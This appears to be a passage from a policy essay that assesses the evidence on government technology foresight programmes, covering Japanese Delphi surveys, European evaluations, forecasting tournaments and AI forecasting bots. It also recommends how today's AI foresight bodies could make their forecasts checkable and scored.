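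In Hungary, government documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology drew on the programme, sometimes word for word. This is better evidence than a survey, because anyone can compare the texts. It shows that officials found the passages useful, or at least convenient, but it doesn't show that the policies improved. The evaluators also ran a survey, which drew 62 responses. Respondents thought the most important effects were longer-term thinking and more contact between disciplines, but saw little progress towards the programme's original objectives.

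Reviewers disagree about what the Swedish evaluation shows. Harper cites it as evidence of a major shift in national research policy towards applied research. Havas and colleagues find little sign in it of direct political influence, and point out that officials were preparing a research bill and a national innovation strategy at the same time, which could instead explain any shift in policy.

This problem is common because the people who lead foresight exercises often already advise ministries. Havas and colleagues quote an American official body as saying that some or all of the British programme's successes might have happened anyway, perhaps later. They reply that a vision many people worked out together is more likely to succeed than one expert's idea. That is plausible, but they offer no comparison to support it.

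Harper's wider review covers thirteen countries and one European project. Most of the evaluations it draws on were light, and some were largely self-reviews. The review found examples of new networks and research programmes, but no evaluation had conclusively shown the final effects governments want, such as stronger national innovation or more competitive products.

South Korea had one of the most direct links between foresight and policy. A 2001 law requires regular exercises and the use of their results, and the government adopted 90 of the 200 technologies from its 2008 exercise as national priorities, but Harper reports doubts about whether it would keep funding foresight without more tangible results. Germany's Futur programme shows the risk of evaluating too early. In 2003 a panel found that the programme had addressed all its aims and should continue, but it ended two years later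 with a modest impact and much criticism from companies.

Meissner's survey of national programmes found that countries that scored higher on a combined measure of foresight tended to be more innovative. Meissner accepts that this doesn't show one caused the other. A country with capable ministries and plenty of research money would probably do well on both.

### What Japan's participants thought

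Yoda's survey was much larger than Hungary's, and its results were less favorable. Yoda asked scientists and engineers about five exercises they had taken part in between 1995 and 2007. Three were Delphi surveys, and two were studies meant to inform the government's Innovation 25 strategy. The online questionnaire drew 577 responses, but response rates were only 13 to 28%.

Of the 553 people who rated the overall impact on policy, 43% called it weak or moderately weak and 16% called it strong or moderately strong. The rest chose the middle option. About 80% thought the impact was inadequate. Participants in the Delphi surveys rated the surveys' help in setting research priorities highest, at just above the midpoint.

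Most of the dissatisfied respondents blamed other people. Around half of those from the Delphi surveys said the government had made too little effort to use the results, and about 60% blamed a lack of public interest. Only 4 to 7% blamed the method. The questionnaire did not list inaccurate forecasts as a possible reason, so its results can't show whether officials ignored the surveys because they distrusted the forecast dates.

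Yoda also interviewed a few panel members. One said that studies like the Delphi survey were shelved, and another compared the results to a dictionary, too general for specific policy choices. All the interviewees from the two Innovation 25 studies said that the government had used their work. Those studies had a definite customer and a deadline, which the Delphi surveys often lacked.

Participants may not have been good judges of what happened inside ministries. The sixth Delphi survey held its final round in December 1996, five months after the government adopted its first five-year science plan. The eighth finished well before the third plan. Yet participants' average impact ratings for the two surveys were 2.5 and 2.7 out of 5, not a statistically significant difference. Either the better timing made little difference to the survey's impact, or participants could not see the impact it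 had.

People who kept track of policy after the exercise saw more impact, perhaps because they were better informed or more committed to foresight. But even the panel members who followed policy most closely rated the impact at only 3.1 on average, and there were just seven of them. Yoda worked at the institute that helped to run the surveys, so he had no obvious reason to play down their influence.

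### Whether anyone measured better decisions

The National Research Council's standard is sensible but harder to apply than a hit rate. Evaluators have to wait just as long to see whether a decision was good, and they also have to estimate what the government would have decided without the forecast. The four European evaluations and Yoda's survey measured use, satisfaction and new contacts, but none of them made that estimate.

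The use of foresight in policy is a poor measure of its benefit. Participants in Farhorizon, the European project in Harper's review, questioned whether carrying out a recommendation necessarily leads to a good outcome. Evaluators who counted only adopted recommendations would rate a ministry a success even if the advice it followed was bad.

Britain planned to evaluate its foresight programme with a set of indicators, but the organisers switched to a softer approach because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object to anything intrusive. A later study by the School of International Futures for the UK government still found only limited evidence of foresight's impact.

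Afanasyev, Cervantes and Meissner (2014), in *Towards FET Concept*, find no conclusive evidence that foresight affects innovation in companies. They also write that participants always gain something, whatever the outcome. If that is true, evaluators can't use this gain to tell a good programme from a bad one.

A government could better test foresight's effect on policy by introducing it in some departments before others, having both groups record their choices and reasons, and comparing the results years later. It should also compare costs, because an ordinary conference might produce as many useful contacts for less money.

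### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Warnings about the ozone layer are the best example of predictions that helped prevent what they predicted. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what continued emissions would have done, so there is evidence that the restrictions prevented serious damage, beyond the fact that it didn't happen.

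The other examples from EUISS are less clear. Technicians fixed many computers before 2000, but some countries that made much less effort also had few serious failures. The article credits United Nations reports with reducing infections and deaths from HIV/AIDS, but new drugs prevented many of those deaths, and the reports were at most one reason patients received them.

These were all warnings of harm, whereas most failed technology forecasts were promises of benefits. No government wanted to prevent an HIV vaccine, for example. Cuhls mentions decisions to drop a technology after reading a forecast, but these probably explain only a minority of the misses. Authors can also word a warning so that it stays testable after people act on it. "If emissions continue at this rate, the ozone layer will shrink by this much" can still be tested after emissions fall, provided that scientists can model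 what would have happened otherwise.

Evidence for self-fulfilling forecasts is weaker. Yoda describes a model by Hajime Eto in which a Delphi survey creates agreement on important topics, and the agreement attracts money and researchers that make the forecasts come true. Cuhls found some support for the claim about money, since appearing in the surveys helped earthquake research and solar cells keep their funding. But funding doesn't guarantee success, and nobody can yet predict the date of a major earthquake. Nanotechnology's funding also rose after the trillion-dollar forecast, but perhaps for other reasons.

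Japan's 70% realization rate doesn't show whether its surveys influenced policy, because accurate forecasts that nobody read would produce the same figure. Yoda's respondents doubted that the surveys had much influence, which makes it less likely that the surveys caused most of the developments they correctly predicted.

When a forecast fulfils itself, its success may be misleading. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that forecasters don't necessarily deserve credit for true predictions if the predictions made themselves true. They also link such prophecies to failures of accountability and correction. Suppose experts predict that one type of battery will win, and the government then funds only that type. Auditors would count the forecast as correct even if a rival battery would have been cheaper and better, and nobody would have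 much reason to look for the mistake.

If defenders of foresight can explain any forecast that missed as a warning that worked and any that came true as proof of influence, no outcome could count against them. They therefore have to show who acted on a particular forecast and what changed as a result.

### The case for keeping score anyway

Some people who value foresight for reasons other than accuracy still want to score it. EUISS calls foresight a creative exercise that doesn't have to be fully accurate to be useful, but concludes that "only scorekeeping and regular review" will improve it. In the same article, EUISS says that computer translation will always need a human translator, a claim that needs review now that people routinely rely on translation software without one.

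In Nesta's *Prediction and learning*, Geoff Mulgan, then the foundation's chief executive, argues that people learn by predicting the results of their actions and seeing what happens. He wants experts and officials to make specific predictions and explain publicly what they learned from the wrong ones. He lists several of his own wrong predictions, including one that every British household would have a fibre connection by 2000.

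Scoring forecasts might make forecasters more cautious or vague, since vague claims are hard to prove wrong. EUISS warns that shaming people for bad predictions would stifle foresight, and Mulgan also wants to avoid a culture of blame. These risks are a good reason to review forecasts without punishing the people who made them, and to count vague claims against a report instead of leaving them out. Forecasters who mean to set an ambitious goal can avoid the problem by calling it a goal.

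### Which uses need accuracy

How much accuracy matters depends on what a government does with the results.

| Use of foresight | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|
| Introducing people who would not otherwise meet | Nothing about the future |
| Getting officials to consider more possibilities | No dates, but the range should include the most important developments |
| Warning of a danger | Its cause and rough size |
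| Choosing which research to fund | Which technologies are feasible, and roughly in what order |
| Timing purchases, infrastructure or laws | The date, to within a few years |
| Agreeing on a shared goal | Whether people can achieve it and, if their plans depend on each other, when |

A ministry that sets budgets by expected dates needs those dates to be accurate. If it builds facilities for a technology that experts expect in five years, and the technology takes fifteen, the facilities will stand idle for a decade. British experts' dates were consistently too early and could easily have caused this mistake. If the ministry only has to decide which research to support first, the order matters more than the exact years. Japan's respondents were fairly good at telling near technologies from distant ones.

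Coordination, which defenders count among foresight's main benefits, can make a wrong forecast more harmful. When companies disagree about the future, some of them will probably prepare for what actually happens. If they had all planned around Japan's ISDN forecast, they would all have been wrong.

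## How today's AI foresight bodies work, and what the record asks of them

Several public bodies now publish regular assessments of where AI is heading. Most describe scenarios or measure today's systems, and they rarely give their own probabilities, so their accuracy will be hard to judge in 2030. Forecasting tournaments are much easier to score, but governments have mainly tested them on events less than about a year away.

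### What the main bodies publish

The *International AI Safety Report* contains the most numbers. Independent experts write it, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) combines other people's forecasts with extrapolated trends and four scenarios. It cites a survey in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of a set of hard mathematics problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In another study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

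Bengio and colleagues also look back briefly at the 2025 edition, writing that events have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" it outlined. This is a general impression rather than a score, and the 2025 edition had reported such wide disagreement about the pace of progress that most outcomes would have matched someone's view. Even their description of current AI capabilities was soon out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that most experts agreed AI could not do mathematics that needs novel insight. By the end of the year, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

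The four scenarios come from the OECD report *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts and described futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rated each future from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language and physical manipulation, so an assessor in 2030 could compare the ratings with real systems. They assigned no probabilities because they considered the uncertainty too great. The experts expected roughly the "slows" or "continues" scenario, but Hobbs and colleagues left this out of their executive summary, although a policymaker would want to know it.

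One of the four scenarios already looks wrong. In the "stalls" scenario, the AI of 2030 handles tasks that take people hours and relies on detailed human support. By late 2026, less than a year after the scenario was published, agents were finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, which replace a set written in 2023. The office did not assess how likely the scenarios were, and it assumed that the British government would not intervene. Both choices suit the report's purpose of letting officials test policies against very different futures. For the 2023 set, the team took five uncertainties, each with two extremes, and combined them in all 32 possible ways. It kept the 13 coherent combinations, and experts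 voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Readers therefore have no reason to think that those five are equally likely or include the most likely future.

The same document lists findings that hold in most or all of the scenarios, including that AI's capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably keep dominating the most advanced models. These are effectively forecasts, although the office says they aren't predictions. The one about capabilities is almost certain to come true.

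The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped with these scenarios but mainly publishes measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber security tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. This estimate becomes a forecast only when someone extends the trend to a particular date.

The newest body is a United Nations panel of 40 scientists. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sorts future developments into short, medium and long term without saying how many years each covers. The short-term list includes early AI agents doing real-world tasks, which already existed when the panel published. The long-term list includes agents that improve themselves, a forecast that nobody can prove wrong because it has no date. The panel's first comprehensive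 report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement.

| Body | Dates | Probabilities | Scenarios | Updates | Check on earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Some, mostly from outside studies | Only other people's | Four, from the OECD | Yearly, plus two shorter updates in late 2025 | A general comparison |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly present measurements | None | Helped with the British set | As it tests new models | Compares new test results with old ones |
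| Government Office for Science | 2030 | None | Five | 2023 set, rewritten in 2026 | Compares the two sets |
| OECD | 2030 | None | Four | First set in 2026 | Nothing to check yet |
| United Nations panel | None for its own outlook | Only other people's | None | Yearly, plus briefs on single topics | Nothing to check yet |

### How a tournament scores forecasts

A forecasting tournament gives many people the same questions, each with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. The forecasters state probabilities and can change them as news arrives. Organisers often grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

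Forecasting tournaments need many questions because a good forecaster can score badly on any one of them. Superforecasters gave AI a 2% chance of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. It won, so their Brier score on that question, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, was (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96. The AI experts, who said 9%, scored 0.83, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But a forecaster who gives 2% to each of a hundred events, two of which happen, has an average score of (2 × 0.9604 + 98 × 0.0004) ÷ 100, or about 0.02, which is excellent.

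The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasters should be compared on the same questions, because easy questions make everyone look accurate. Many tournaments also average the score over every day a question is open, so forecasters gain by correcting a mistake early, which a body that publishes once a year can't do.

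### What governments have tried

The largest government trial was a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams led by university researchers forecast hundreds of events, such as elections, conflicts and treaties, and IARPA compared their accuracy with that of a control group's average forecast. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams. Tetlock had an interest in presenting his team favorably, but IARPA chose the questions and the benchmark.

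The team gave its volunteers about an hour of training in probability, had many of them work in groups, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. An official body could copy all of this cheaply.

The tournament's main limitation is its short horizon. Nearly all the questions concerned events between a month and a year ahead, and in Tetlock's earlier research experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years. So while the tournament is strong evidence that some people can forecast the next year's events well, it is very weak evidence that anyone can assign useful probabilities to forecasts about technology in 2045.

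IARPA also tried technology forecasting through its Forecasting Science and Technology programme, which Sylak-Glassman and colleagues describe as combining many experts' judgements about technical milestones. Its public website, SciCast, let thousands of people bet points on questions with set dates, but it closed in 2015 after about a year and a half. It could therefore test only forecasts of milestones months away, not the kind of question asked in Japan's surveys. This experience fits Sylak-Glassman and colleagues' view that prediction markets suit short-term forecasting and trend extrapolation suits longer horizons.

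British intelligence officials opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. In the United States, a public platform called INFER has collected forecasts for policymakers, first through the University of Maryland and later through RAND. Most questions on both platforms have been about events a few months to two years away. The British platform's scores are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its forecasts have been more accurate than ordinary assessments.

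### AI systems against professional forecasters

AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting website Metaculus set 348 questions in the second quarter of 2025, and ten professionals answered 96 of them. The professionals outscored the best AI bots by 20 points per question. Between January and May 2026, Metaculus ran 173 bots on 297 questions. Professionals answered 99 of them, and their lead almost disappeared.

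The points are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability roughly a fifth higher than the bots did.

These results slightly overstate the bots' skill, because Metaculus compared the professionals with the ten bots that finished highest, and an official choosing a bot in January would not have known which those would be. Bots also do better than the models they are built on. Metaculus runs ordinary models with one fixed prompt, and in May 2026 the best of these were close to the combined forecast of the site's users but still well behind the professionals. Developers improve on this by, for example, combining several forecasts. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* found that, among winning bots in late 2025, the practice most closely linked to a high score was capping probabilities so that none came too close to 0 or 100%. Human committees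 could easily adopt the same rule.

A second test points the same way but is open to more doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with elite human forecasters on a common set of questions. A critique, *The copier line*, points out that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Some of the parity may therefore come from humans and AI following market prices about equally well, which they could not do on most long-range technology questions because those have no market.

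For an official body, the main benefit of bots would be volume. They can answer hundreds of questions for little money and do so again every week, which no expert panel would agree to. Staff could use the answers as a baseline for the experts, or to find the questions where people and machines disagree most. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, from the American political science group Bright Line Watch (2026), is a model they could follow. It shows expert, public and AI probabilities side by side, with the AI systems' reasoning and a record of which questions have been decided.

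Bots also bring new problems. A typical Metaculus question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in one quarter, which is much narrower and shorter-term than asking how AI will affect work by 2035. No AI forecaster has a ten-year record, and testing one on old questions is unreliable because the answers may be in the model's training data. Metaculus doesn't require bots in its main contests to update their forecasts, so the important skill of updating goes largely untested. Many bots use the same few models and may therefore make the same mistakes. When the question is how fast AI will improve, the company that built the forecaster usually has a financial interest in the answer.

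### Seven practices and what they cost

The table sets seven possible practices against the evidence from past foresight and from tournaments.

| Practice | Best evidence for it | Strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims that readers can check | Three of the twenty NBIC claims of 2002 were too vague to score | Strong for judging forecasts, unknown for improving them | Careful drafting, and pressure to ignore what is hard to measure |
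| State probabilities | IARPA's geopolitical tournament | Strong up to a year, weak beyond five | Numbers that can look more exact than they are |
| Forecast capability and use separately | Chatbots spread at once, while unstaffed farms remain rare | Moderate, from a small number of cases | Twice as many questions |
| Publish audits | Japan has audited its surveys since the early 1990s | Strong that it can be done, weak that it improves accuracy | Experts' time and some embarrassment |
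| Report minority views | Japan's median dates hid the few experts who expected early breakthroughs | Weak, mostly single examples | Longer documents, and readers who pick the view they like |
| Include a baseline | O'Hanlon would have matched more of his later grades by answering "moderate" every time | Strong | Very little |
| Update often | The trend in AI task length went out of date within months | Strong for AI, weaker for slow-moving fields | Staff time, and plans that keep changing |

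Checkable wording and probabilities work best together. The Government Office for Science writes that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" than in 2026. British intelligence assessments use a standard scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75%. That seems much too low for a trend that had visibly continued within months, so the office probably meant the word loosely. It could have named a public test, a score and a date, and said how confident it was. If that is too much for every sentence, using the government's own scale would take almost no effort.

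Scenarios can also produce checkable claims. The officials whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed wanted alerts when an indicator passed a preset level. A scenario team could choose two or three such levels for each future, such as the length of task that agents complete reliably or the share of firms that let agents spend money. Forecasters could then give a probability for each level and year. A reader in 2027 would have an early idea of which scenario was proving closest to events, instead of having to wait until 2030 to judge.

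For AI, separating capability from use may be the most valuable of the seven practices. The United Nations panel describes a survey in which economists and other forecasters estimated American productivity growth up to 2030. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how the economy would respond. A single date for "AI does a secretary's work" would hide that disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often take another three to five years to win approval and fit into clinics. Japan already collects separate dates for capability and use in its surveys, so the practice is feasible.

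Recent measurements of AI agents support the case for frequent updates. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 agents succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, and that the length of tasks they could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. Even if the 2.5-hour figure dated from the first day of 2025, the trend would have reached only about nine hours by February 2026. The Government Office for Science gives 12 hours for that month, at about the same success rate. The trend Bengio and colleagues published was therefore probably already too slow when their report came out, though measurements of such long tasks are noisy and part of the gap may be error.

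To update often, a foresight body could revise a page of twenty probabilities each quarter. That would be enough to show officials that something had changed, and the rest of the analysis could stay annual.

Audits need independent judges and rules fixed before the results are known. In Japan, people preparing the next survey judged the old ones, and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the survey that confirmed its own nanotechnology forecast. A statistical office or university group would be a better judge, using a list of claims and a rule for judging their timing, both published with the original report. Audits may not improve later forecasts, so the stronger argument for them is that readers would know how far to trust the next report.

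International panels have particular difficulty representing minority views. The United Nations panel states that its report represents a broad consensus and that members need not endorse every point. This protects members who disagree, but readers can't tell which points they disputed. It would be more useful to publish the range of anonymous answers, with the reasons for the highest and lowest. These answers would have to cover ordinary disagreements as well as dramatic ones, because a report full of unlikely breakthroughs would be no better a guide than one that gave only the median answer.

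### The case against putting numbers on it

The most serious objection is false precision. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This is a good reason to doubt a claim that some technology has a 37% chance of arriving by 2045. No tournament has shown that anyone can distinguish a 30% chance from a 40% chance that far ahead, and an official might trust the number more than the forecaster who supplied it does.

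The objection is much weaker for the next few years, the period these AI reports mostly cover. If a body only calls four futures plausible, each reader has to supply the probabilities, usually without noticing and with less information than the experts had. Even a wide band such as "20 to 50%" would be more informative than "plausible", and a scorer could check a large set of such bands. For longer horizons, a body could give the order in which it expects developments, since Japan's respondents predicted order better than dates.

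Political pressure may be harder to deal with. One of the British scenarios includes a fall in AI share prices in 2028 that temporarily slows the economy. This is harmless as a story, but if the government announced a 40% chance of the same event, investors might sell, and ministers would be asked what they were doing to prevent it. Officials who expected that reaction could adjust the number or drop the question. A panel with nominees from thirty countries might also negotiate a figure that none of its members believed.

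Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this by relaying forecasts from outside groups, so governments can discuss a number without being responsible for it. But the outside groups choose the questions. An official body could commission answers to its own questions and promise in advance to publish them unchanged. That promise would matter more than the scoring rule, because ministers who can suppress an awkward forecast will eventually be tempted to do it.

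Scoring can also lead a team that wants a good record to choose easy questions, and a baseline only partly reveals this. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a model that gets 90% on a programming test may still be unable to build working software. People outside the forecasting team, such as the departments that will use the answers, should therefore choose at least some of the questions. They will often ask about things that are hard to measure, such as whether AI is making entry-level jobs worse. Agreeing on a definition that captures most of what the department cares about may then take longer than making the forecast.
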